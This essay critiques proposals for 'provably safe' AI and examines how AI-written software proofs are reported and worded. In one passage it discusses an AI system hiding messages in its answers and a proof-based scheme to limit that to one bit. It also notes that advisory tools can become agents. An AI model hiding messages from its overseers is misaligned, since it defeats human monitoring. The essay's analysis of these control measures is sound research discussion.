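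Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want DNA-making machines that prove each sequence safe for humans, which would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied, in the comments on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark meant something much simpler. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This answers the objection because it needs no new biology. But the proof then shows only that the machine keeps to the list. Calling the machine "provably safe" leaves out the condition that the board approved only safe sequences.

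Ammann suggests over-approximating instead, by checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one way a sequence might do harm.

Dickson's point about complex threats holds for any threat that depends on how individual people behave, because Ammann concedes that the approach suits such problems poorly. To stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information. One commenter asked how much valuable work could meet this requirement. Probably little could, since an essay or a bridge design has many acceptable versions.

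AI has made more progress on Dickson's fourth step. In early 2025 Ammann cited a mathematics benchmark on which AI provers had improved from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026 AI systems had written the proofs for 123 software libraries and for Signal's core protections, so they can write proofs on a large scale. The evidence about specification is more mixed, since people still reviewed the broader test harnesses that AI agents wrote for Lim and colleagues. A power grid will be much harder to specify than a library.

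Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to show that a proof belongs to a particular machine. This would help, but the guarantee would then hold only if the hardware resists tampering.

Hatfield-Dodds would rather people studied the possible threats directly than argued about whether a world model is accurate. Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, answers that every approach relies on beliefs about the world and that this one makes them visible. The reply is fair because people who study threats directly also have to assume they have covered the important ones, but making beliefs visible doesn't make the world model more likely to be right.

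Omohundro's reply about machine learning is that an AI system could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. This is less convincing because it assumes that people can state their problems formally and won't use a more convenient system without the proofs. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a simple loop can turn an AI tool that gives advice into an agent that acts on it.

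A critic who is apparently Hatfield-Dodds also objected in the comments that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood fields when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary. The critic admits that the two arguments often come from different people. Even so, this is the most serious complaint, because someone who hears both may expect a guarantee that nobody has shown to be feasible. Listing assumptions won't correct that expectation unless advocates name the systems they have in mind.

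A system with a conditional guarantee still needs monitoring to check that the assumptions hold. Nuclear operators, for example, check the pressure in their accumulators because the safety analysis depends on it. The claim that monitoring a running system would be "entirely pointless" if people believed they had a guarantee is true only of an unconditional guarantee. It suggests that the word "guarantee" can mislead experts too.

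### How the 2026 software proofs were reported

Three news reports on the AI-written software proofs were more careful than the coverage of VIPER, though three reports don't show what most readers saw. EconoTimes' headline said that Google DeepMind had verified "a Compiled Signal Harness" rather than Signal's protocol, which is a narrower claim than the one in the company's own title. Newzroom dot Africa kept the condition that the team had chosen which properties to prove. OpenNET's list of risks that the library proofs don't cover is consistent with the limits that Lim and colleagues give.

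The harness is the condition that readers of the library results are most likely to miss. "Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries" is true, but it sounds as though the proofs cover everything each library does, rather than only the calls in its harness.

### Wording a claim

Cohn recommended that anyone who calls a system "verified" should state which features the proof leaves out, how detailed the models are and what the proof assumes about normal operation. The result for cJSON, one of the libraries that Lim and colleagues measured, shows how much difference this makes. A misleading version might read:

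> AI has proved that cJSON is secure.

Adding a general caveat makes the claim more defensible but hardly more informative:

> AI has proved that cJSON is free of memory errors, subject to modeling assumptions.

An exact version can still be readable:

A computer-checked proof shows that a test program using 6.5% of cJSON's functions never crashes or misuses memory on any input under 64 MB. It applies to a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor that works as modeled. It does not cover programs that use cJSON in other ways.

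The last version is too long for a headline. A shorter one, "AI proves cJSON test program free of memory errors", still limits the claim to the test program rather than the whole library.

There is little evidence here about which version non-experts would understand. Murray and van Oorschot believe that many people take "proved secure" to mean secure against every possible attack, but they cite no study of readers. Their page count measures what people published, and the VIPER lawsuit shows only what one company alleged after losing money. Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by giving each reader one of the three versions and asking whether a crash in a program with two threads would contradict it. The correct answer is no, and the share of readers who get it wrong would show how well each version conveys the condition about threads.
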